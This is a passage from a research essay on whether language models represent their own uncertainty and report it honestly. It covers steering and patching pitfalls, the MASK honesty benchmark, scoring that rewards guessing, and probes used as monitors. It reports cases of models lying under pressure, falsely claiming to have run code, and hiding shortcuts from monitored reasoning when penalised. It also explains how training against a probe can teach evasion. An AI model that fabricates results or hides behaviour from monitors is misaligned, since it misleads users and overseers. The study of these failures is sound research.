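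Luo and colleagues found that shuffling often leaves much of the original vector in place. Suppose that all the pairs differ along much the same line. Reversing some of them at random cancels most of the difference, but whatever remains still lies along that line, and the researchers then scale it back up. The cosine similarity between shuffled vectors and the original averages about zero, with a standard deviation of roughly

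A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|),

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i, u is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58.

A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the original, and all four had similarities above 0.8. The original vector failed this comparison by the researchers' preset criterion, but this is weak evidence against it because the four vectors with larger effects were nearly copies of it.

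Even vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the original had 73% of its effect on average, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. If confidence vectors behave the same way, Gemma 4's verbal and log-probability vectors overlapped enough that each would have produced most of the other's effect if Kumaran had not removed the overlap.

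*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied all three kinds of control to 109 steering settings, covering seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The real vectors raised or lowered the probability of the target answer, as intended, by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the controls averaged close to zero. This is good evidence that a vector's direction matters for more than one behaviour. But shuffled vectors point towards the original about as often as away from it, so even large effects can cancel out on average. The spread of the control effects is therefore more informative than their average. Raj also compared each vector with the extremes of its controls, but this comparison is rough because each setting had only 20 controls of each kind.

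A vector can pass all these tests and still be mislabeled. Luo and colleagues' sycophancy vectors were supposed to make models correct users who are wrong. The researchers tested them on two models with two scoring methods, and in all four cases the score rose when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it fell when the user was right, so in those cases the model may just have become more inclined to contradict people. For confidence, the equivalent test is to offer the model bets both for and against its answer.

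### Strength and competence

Researchers can also vary the strength of steering and plot a dose–response curve. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As the strength increased, the target behaviour typically grew stronger and then weaker, while the responses became steadily less coherent and relevant. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 80 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. An effect that appears only at high strength may therefore result from the model's loss of coherence.

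Adding a vector that controls confidence should have some effect at low strength, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. When Raj's models wrote free-form answers, adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0-to-4 scale. This looks more like general damage to the model than control over hallucination.

Loss of competence is an awkward confound for confidence in particular, because a model that has become worse at a task ought to be less confident. Miao and Ungar found that steering stated confidence while a model solved problems also lowered its accuracy. Raj therefore treated capability as a constraint. For each behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose the setting with the largest effect that kept estimated losses on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested it on new questions:

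| Limit on accuracy loss | Settings tested | Settings that kept both the effect and the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Some failures at the tightest limit may only reflect uncertainty in the estimates. But the three benchmarks also missed real losses. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on school-level maths problems, which were not among the benchmarks, fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

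The most useful test of whether steering with a confidence vector also changes capability uses the same questions as the confidence experiment, but doesn't let the model abstain. If the model gives the same answers with and without steering in this test, a change in its ability to answer the questions cannot explain a change in how often it abstains.

### Activations outside the natural range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intervention can easily put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each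 coordinate came from a natural activation.

The researchers found departures of this kind in real models when they applied three common techniques, including patching along a difference between averages. Some published experiments go much further, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

Pushing activations outside their natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the change, but it misleads researchers if the change activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The model may then behave as they predicted, but by a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

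Grant and colleagues detect such departures by comparing altered activations with natural ones, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. The study of stored confidence in Gemma relied on cosine similarity, which can miss a large departure. Suppose an activation vector has length 200, and natural activations have a standard deviation of 1 along a steering direction perpendicular to it. Adding 10 units in that direction moves the activation by 10 standard deviations, but its cosine similarity with the original is 0.999. Researchers should also report the shift in standard deviations along the steering direction. If the shift is too large, they can repeat the experiment with a weaker vector and check whether a smaller effect remains.

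### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Patching seems safer than steering because the inserted values come from the model itself. But researchers often patch only one direction within a state, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how that can mislead. The network converts its input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

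output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Here h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h₃ passes the input to the output.

Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch didn't change h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has activated h₂, which is never active in an ordinary run.

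Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 Small, when the model had to choose which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Patching along a trained direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching all of that layer's activations increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% in the same test. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

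Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, they remove the ignored part of (0, 0, 1), the direction that reads h₃. Patching along what remains raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5.

That result depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. Scaling it back to unit length makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the part that has no effect from either direction leaves only that one. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

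Wu and colleagues consider that evidence weak as well, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the answer, so one that halves the preference matters even if it rarely reverses it. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion", as Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as an interesting discovery about the network's latent structure. But a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs is not evidence that a model uses a confidence signal.

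*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. It compares patching one direction with patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state involves no training and transfers only what the model computed there. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. Directions trained to have a large effect tend to be such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way shifted the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did.

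The clearest sign that a direction is misleading is that patching it works where patching the whole state does nothing or has the opposite effect, as in GPT-2's MLP layer. A larger effect than the whole state's isn't proof, because even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had one (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

The swap experiments on Gemma's stated confidence avoid this problem because they replace the whole state at the newline. Vectors computed as differences between averages are also less risky than trained directions, since nobody optimised them to have a large effect.

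### Ablations that other components hide

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a component that the model uses look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others, who found that when researchers remove a component, later ones that are normally inactive can take over. Suppose a component raises the logit for abstaining by 2.0, and a later attention head adds 1.7 only when that contribution is missing. Removing the component then lowers the logit by just 0.3, and a researcher might conclude that the component hardly matters.

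To check for this, researchers can look for later components whose activity changes after the ablation, then repeat the ablation with those components frozen at their original values. In the example, freezing the attention head would reveal the full drop of 2.0. Researchers can also remove both components together, which also works when both are normally active and hold overlapping information, as the newline and the last answer token seemed to in the error-detection experiments on Gemma.

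Freezing combines activations from two different runs. The combination may lie outside the natural range, so it needs the same check as any other intervention.

### A worked checklist

Suppose that researchers make a vector from trivia answers with high and low verbal confidence. Adding it at full strength lowers a model's abstention rate from 30% to 12%. They then run nine checks, with these invented results:

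| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors matched on KL divergence | 200 vectors change abstention by 2 points on average and 6 at most | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | 5 of 200 vectors match the effect, all with a similarity above 0.85 to the original | Inconclusive |
| Strength and sign | Half strength gives 21% abstention, and subtracting the vector gives 47% | Pass |
| Same questions, no option to abstain | Accuracy is 64% before and 63% after, and 97% of answers are the same | Pass |
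| Length and tone | Free-form answers become shorter and more assertive; with one-token answers, abstention still falls to 14% | Pass for length, open for tone |
| Natural range | The shift is 6 standard deviations at full strength and 1.5 at quarter strength, where abstention is 26% | Fail at full strength, pass at quarter strength |
| Patching the direction or the whole state | The direction lowers abstention by 9 points and the whole state by 15 | Pass |
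| Ablating the direction | The AUROC of abstention for detecting errors falls from 0.70 to 0.69, or to 0.60 with later components frozen | Pass once frozen |
| Opposite bets | The model bets on its answer 70% of the time instead of 55%, and against it 42% instead of 30% | Fail |

The vector has a specific and graded effect that neither competence nor length explains. But it makes the model accept more bets both for and against its own answers. If it only made the model surer of its answers, the model would accept fewer bets against them, so the vector seems to make the model more willing to act. The bets should be repeated at quarter strength, because full strength pushes activations outside their natural range. If the model still accepts more bets against its answers, the vector should not be called a "confidence vector".

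The ablation complicates this, because removing the direction made abstention a worse predictor of errors. That would be unexpected if the direction carried only a readiness to act. The vector may therefore combine a confidence signal with a general willingness to commit. The researchers could try to separate the two by building a new vector that contrasts answers the model bets on with answers it bets against. The model bets in both cases, so a general willingness to bet should largely cancel out.

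## Why does it matter for honesty and calibration?

When Qwen3-14B named York as the 1990 European City of Culture and put its confidence at 85%, at least three different faults could have made it overconfident:

- Missing signal: nothing in the model distinguished this answer from the ones it gets right.
- Unused signal: some internal state registered that the answer was doubtful, but this affected neither the model's decision to answer nor the number it stated.
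- Misreported signal: the model acted on its doubt in other ways, for instance by turning down a bet on York, but stated a number that didn't match.

A confident mistake looks the same to a user whichever fault in the model caused it. But a fix for one fault may not help with another, and only misreporting an internal signal of uncertainty could count as dishonest.

### Telling the faults apart

| Fault | Evidence for it | Suitable remedy |
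|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | Probes, token probabilities and repeated sampling all fail to separate these errors from right answers | Teach the model the facts, or let it look them up |
| Unused signal | A signal predicts the errors, but changing it alters neither what the model does nor what it reports | Train the model to abstain when the signal is low |
| Misreported signal | Changing the signal alters what the model does, but the stated confidence is consistently too high or too low | Repair the report |

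The false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied are the closest example of a missing signal, since neither token probabilities nor probes detected them well. This conclusion is provisional, because a better probe might still find a signal.

Training a model to abstain makes its remaining answers more accurate only if the model has some internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and training makes it decline 30 of them. Without a signal, it declines at random and loses, on average, 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the remaining 70 stays at 60%. If it has a signal and 24 of the 30 declined answers would have been wrong, it gets 54 of the remaining 70 right, or 77%.

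Looking facts up is a better remedy, but a system needs a way to decide when to search. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRLA*, used the activations of Mistral-7B to decide. They told the model to pretend to be a confident or an unconfident person while it read a set of statements, and took the main direction in which its activations differed. Their system retrieved documents whenever new content in an answer scored low along that direction. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 53.8% without retrieval, 62.7% with one search before each answer, 72.4% when low token probabilities triggered the search, and 76.4% with CTRLA. CTRLA also steers the model towards honesty and reformulates the search queries, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of the confidence direction.

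Using a model's internal uncertainty to trigger a search is useful when the model lacks a fact and its uncertainty reflects that. It won't trigger a search when the model is confident in a false answer, such as that Obama was born in Chicago. Catching those errors requires searching on every question or using a more knowledgeable model.

Wagner's work on false premises probably shows a signal that the model has but doesn't use. Unsound premises could be detected from Llama's activations, but its ordinary answers didn't take them into account. To confirm that the signal is unused, researchers would have to change it and find that the answers stay the same, with the usual precautions for a null result.

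The claim that a model misreports its uncertainty needs the most evidence, because researchers must show both that an internal signal guides the model's behaviour and that its stated confidence differs from that signal. The swaps between questions in Gemma show that an internal state influences the stated confidence, but they don't show that the stated confidence misrepresents that state. Miao and Ungar's steering correction brings the stated confidence into line with a probe's estimate, but the probe may not be reading the signal that guides the model's behaviour.

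### When is a wrong report dishonest?

A model can be wrong without being dishonest, and tests of honesty often confuse the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Inaccuracy is having a false belief. If a model is asked which city was the City of Culture and the correct answer is Glasgow, a model that says York because it believes York is correct is inaccurate but honest. It would be dishonest if it believed the answer was Glasgow and said York to please a tourist board, even though its belief would be accurate.

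The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. For each one, the researchers ask the model neutral questions to find out what it believes, and separately give it a prompt with a reason to say something false. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers treat the model as having no belief and don't count its reply to the other prompt as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to invent statistics and testing whether it stands by a falsehood it has already stated.

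Ten models from 2024 and 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, but the opposite correlations show why a test of factual accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty.

The definition covers what a model believes but not how strongly it believes it. A model that is 55% sure the answer is York and declares that it was certainly York has not contradicted its belief, so the benchmark would not count this as a lie. A natural extension is to compare the confidence a model states with the confidence it has, but a neutral question may not reveal the confidence it has. If a model says 85% whenever anyone asks, its neutral and pressured reports will agree even if its actual confidence is different, so comparing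 them will not reveal the mismatch. Detecting it requires another measure of the model's confidence, such as its bets or an internal state that guides them.

A clear mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its internal signal may come from a bad readout rather than a lie. Zhao and colleagues traced inflated ratings to much the same components across several datasets, which suggests a fixed tendency to give high numbers. Evidence of intent would come from how the mismatch varies. If a model states 60% when nothing depends on it and 95% when it gains from being believed, while its bets and the internal signal behind them stay the same, a bad readout is hard to defend as the explanation. If the number is 25 points too high whoever asks, and stays too high when the prompt rewards accuracy, a bad readout is the better explanation.

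The benchmark does not test intent. Ren and colleagues built intent into the scenarios by choosing ones where a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. A model that writes a false press release on request may be more like a ghostwriter than a liar, especially if it would tell the person who asked that the text is false.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company uses a wider definition of honesty, which includes calibration as well as asserting only what one believes and not creating false impressions. Under this definition, a model with no signal of its own errors falls short of honesty whenever it sounds sure, even though it conceals nothing. This is a reasonable standard for a product, since users suffer whether or not the model is concealing something, but the narrower definition is more useful for working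 out what has gone wrong.

Whether a model represents its own uncertainty also affects how to judge attempts to make its reports more honest. Ren and colleagues found that steering a model's activations could partly improve its honesty score, which is 1 minus the share of lies. Since an evasive reply doesn't count as a lie, an intervention can also raise the score by making the model more evasive. Steering may do this, since Liu and colleagues found that steering Mistral-7B towards honesty made it refuse more often. A successful intervention should bring the model's stated confidence closer to its actual confidence on the questions it still answers.

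### Why training may favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives separate explanations for why models make things up after their initial training on text and why they still do so after later training.

The first explanation is that some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has to guess unless the date was in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for such arbitrary facts, a well-calibrated model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

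A model that doesn't know a fact may still have a signal that it doesn't know. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. It answered each time even though the variation in its output distribution was a sign that it didn't know.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never state a falsehood, but it would model ordinary text poorly, and the initial training rewards modeling ordinary text well.

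Their explanation for why guessing survives later training is about marking. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has confidence C in its best guess, guessing earns C points on average and abstaining earns zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore beats abstaining. With a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only above the break-even confidence given earlier, λ/(1 + λ). To make the break-even confidence equal to a chosen target t, the examiner sets the penalty at λ = t/(1 − t). (For a target of 75% this gives a penalty of 3. The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a target of 67%.)

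Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other makes guesses that have a 10% chance of being right, so it gets 4 more right and 36 wrong:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −260 |

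When wrong answers carry no penalty, the guessing model ranks higher, even though it has no more knowledge and gives 36 wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that adding a few tests for invented answers will achieve little while the main leaderboards continue to reward guessing.

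"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. The best policy at every target is then to answer if the chance of being right is above the target and to abstain otherwise. This tests whether a model acts on its confidence without asking it to report that confidence as a number. But announcing a penalty will not be enough, since models in the experiments of Wang, Zhou and colleagues barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose. Models would probably have to be trained with this scoring, on varied targets, to learn the policy.

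Marking that checks only the answer rewards guessing, but the scoring arithmetic doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive. The incentive better explains why a model would guess despite an internal signal of uncertainty than why it would misreport that uncertainty, because the score doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds.

Training on human preferences is a more likely source of misreporting. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the reward model trained on their choices inherits this bias. Training can then reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI figure that fits this account, in which GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before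 reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But those are token probabilities, so the figure doesn't show what happened to the confidence the model expressed in words.

### How do current models do?

Anthropic's recent models stand out more for answering factual questions correctly than for declining the ones they can't answer, but a combined score may not show this. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge without web access, and its index rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, ranked first on both this index and the share of questions answered correctly, but 15th on how often it declined instead of answering wrongly.

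A model can have a higher net score (right answers minus wrong ones) than another and still be less likely to decline when it doesn't know, because knowledge and restraint contribute separately to the score. Suppose one model gets 70 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. The first has the higher net score, 50 to 34, but it gave a wrong answer to two thirds of the questions it did not get right, compared with a tenth for the second.

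Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, gives a net score of 0.57 on the public part of the same test. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. If it is a share of all questions, at most 21.5% of the answers were wrong. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

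The extra right and wrong answers must therefore have roughly cancelled out, as if the model had started answering questions on which it had about a 50% chance of being right. With one point lost per error, answering at that confidence neither raises nor lowers the expected score. A hospital or a law firm would have reason to prefer the older model's behaviour, because a wrong answer there does far more harm than an admission of ignorance.

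Anthropic tested honesty under pressure with the public MASK examples and found that Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models it had released since Mythos Preview. When the system prompt (the developer's instructions) asked it to, the model more often contradicted its stated beliefs, for example by writing that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognised that such a claim was false but went along because it judged the request to be low-harm. More knowledge or better calibration would not fix this, because the model already has the right belief.

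In the same card's automated audit, which uses other models to probe Mythos 5.1 in simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had finished a task. Honesty in one setting evidently does not reliably predict honesty in another.

The November system card for the next version, 5.2, reports that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In an exercise with teams of biology experts, it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A model that judges its own trivia answers fairly well can therefore still misjudge its own ideas, for which no answer key exists to train against.

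Counts of right, wrong and declined answers don't measure calibration, because they leave out the model's confidence in each answer. On the chart-reading quiz described earlier, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated almost the same average confidence, but only GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy was close to that level.

### What users infer

Most people never see a confidence score, and judge an answer by its wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence in them. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

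When researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Correcting how a model reports its uncertainty should therefore include correcting the wording of its explanations. A model that internally assigns an answer a 60% probability but defends it in four confident paragraphs will mislead readers, even if it would have said 60% when asked.

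### Using internal signals as monitors and training targets

An internal signal of uncertainty can help users even if no one knows whether the model uses it. A company could run a probe alongside its model and highlight the doubtful parts of an answer, as Obeso and colleagues did for names, dates and citations.

The usefulness of such a monitor depends on how often the model is wrong. Obeso's probe caught 65% of the fabricated items in long answers at a setting that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If 400 of 1,000 items are fabricated, the probe raises 260 correct alarms and 60 false ones, so 81% of its alarms are correct. If a better model fabricates only 50 of 1,000, the probe raises about 33 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a quarter are correct. Users may then learn to ignore the alarms, even though the probe distinguishes fabricated items from genuine ones as well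 as before.

A monitor can also stop working when the topic changes, since probes often fail to transfer to new kinds of questions. For example, a probe that detects how obscure a subject is will work on questions about people but may be useless on a contract or a proof. The company may not notice, because a failing probe still produces numbers.

Using the signal as a training target is riskier. If training penalises the model whenever a probe reads "probably wrong", the model can avoid the penalty by making fewer errors or by abstaining, as intended. But it can also change its activations so that the probe no longer detects the same errors, and nothing in the penalty favours the intended solutions. In October 2026, Google described an analogous accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written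 reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A signal that the model uses is probably somewhat harder to hide in this way. If the state the probe reads also controls when the model abstains, suppressing it will make the model answer questions it should decline, which may lower its training score. This protection is only partial, because training could give the model a second way to control abstention that the probe does not read.

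It is safer to reward outcomes than probe readings. For example, training can charge a model (c − y)² for stating confidence c, where y is 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected charge is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is lowest when c = p. At a 60% chance, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average and stating 95% costs about 0.36. Exaggeration therefore loses points, and the model gains nothing by hiding information from a probe. Researchers can keep the probe out of training and use it as an independent check. If errors fall but the probe's readings don't, or the reverse, they should train a new probe before relying on it again.

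Training with this scoring rule would improve calibration, and it might also teach the model to use a signal it had not been using. But the model could instead learn a separate calculation just for reporting its confidence, while its decisions continue to depend on something else. Its reports would then be well calibrated but would not describe the confidence it acts on.

### Is correlation enough?

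Correlational evidence is enough for detecting errors. Someone deciding which citations to check needs a detector that is accurate on the material at hand, and it doesn't matter whether the model uses the same information. An outside detector may even do better, since it can combine clues that the model doesn't use. For this purpose, a held-out test set shows how well a detector works more directly and with less effort than experiments that patch and steer activations.

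That argument works for judging whether an answer is right, but not for judging whether the model was honest about its confidence. A patient who says he feels well while a thermometer reads 39°C isn't lying, because he didn't consult the thermometer. Similarly, if a probe gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct and the model claims 95%, that does not show that the model misstated its confidence. The information behind the 60% might be present in the activations without affecting anything the model does.

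A case in Anthropic's September card shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator apply a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into words, to a set of conversations, most of which monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It reported that the second won decisively "in my runs", though it had no way to run code. The tool described the model at those words as never having run the test and inventing a story that it had.

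Anthropic labels this "fabrication awareness". The tool's description is accurate and would have been valuable as an alarm. But the activations also encode the conversation, and anyone who read the conversation could tell that no code had run. The description may therefore reflect a fact about the text that the model did not use when it wrote the sentence.

An activation swap like the ones on Gemma could test this. After the model claimed to have run the strategies, researchers would ask whether it had, and insert activations from a matched session in which it had. If its answer changed from no to yes, the model would be using that state to describe its own conduct. The false claim would then look much more like a lie, particularly if the model made such claims more often when it stood to gain from them.
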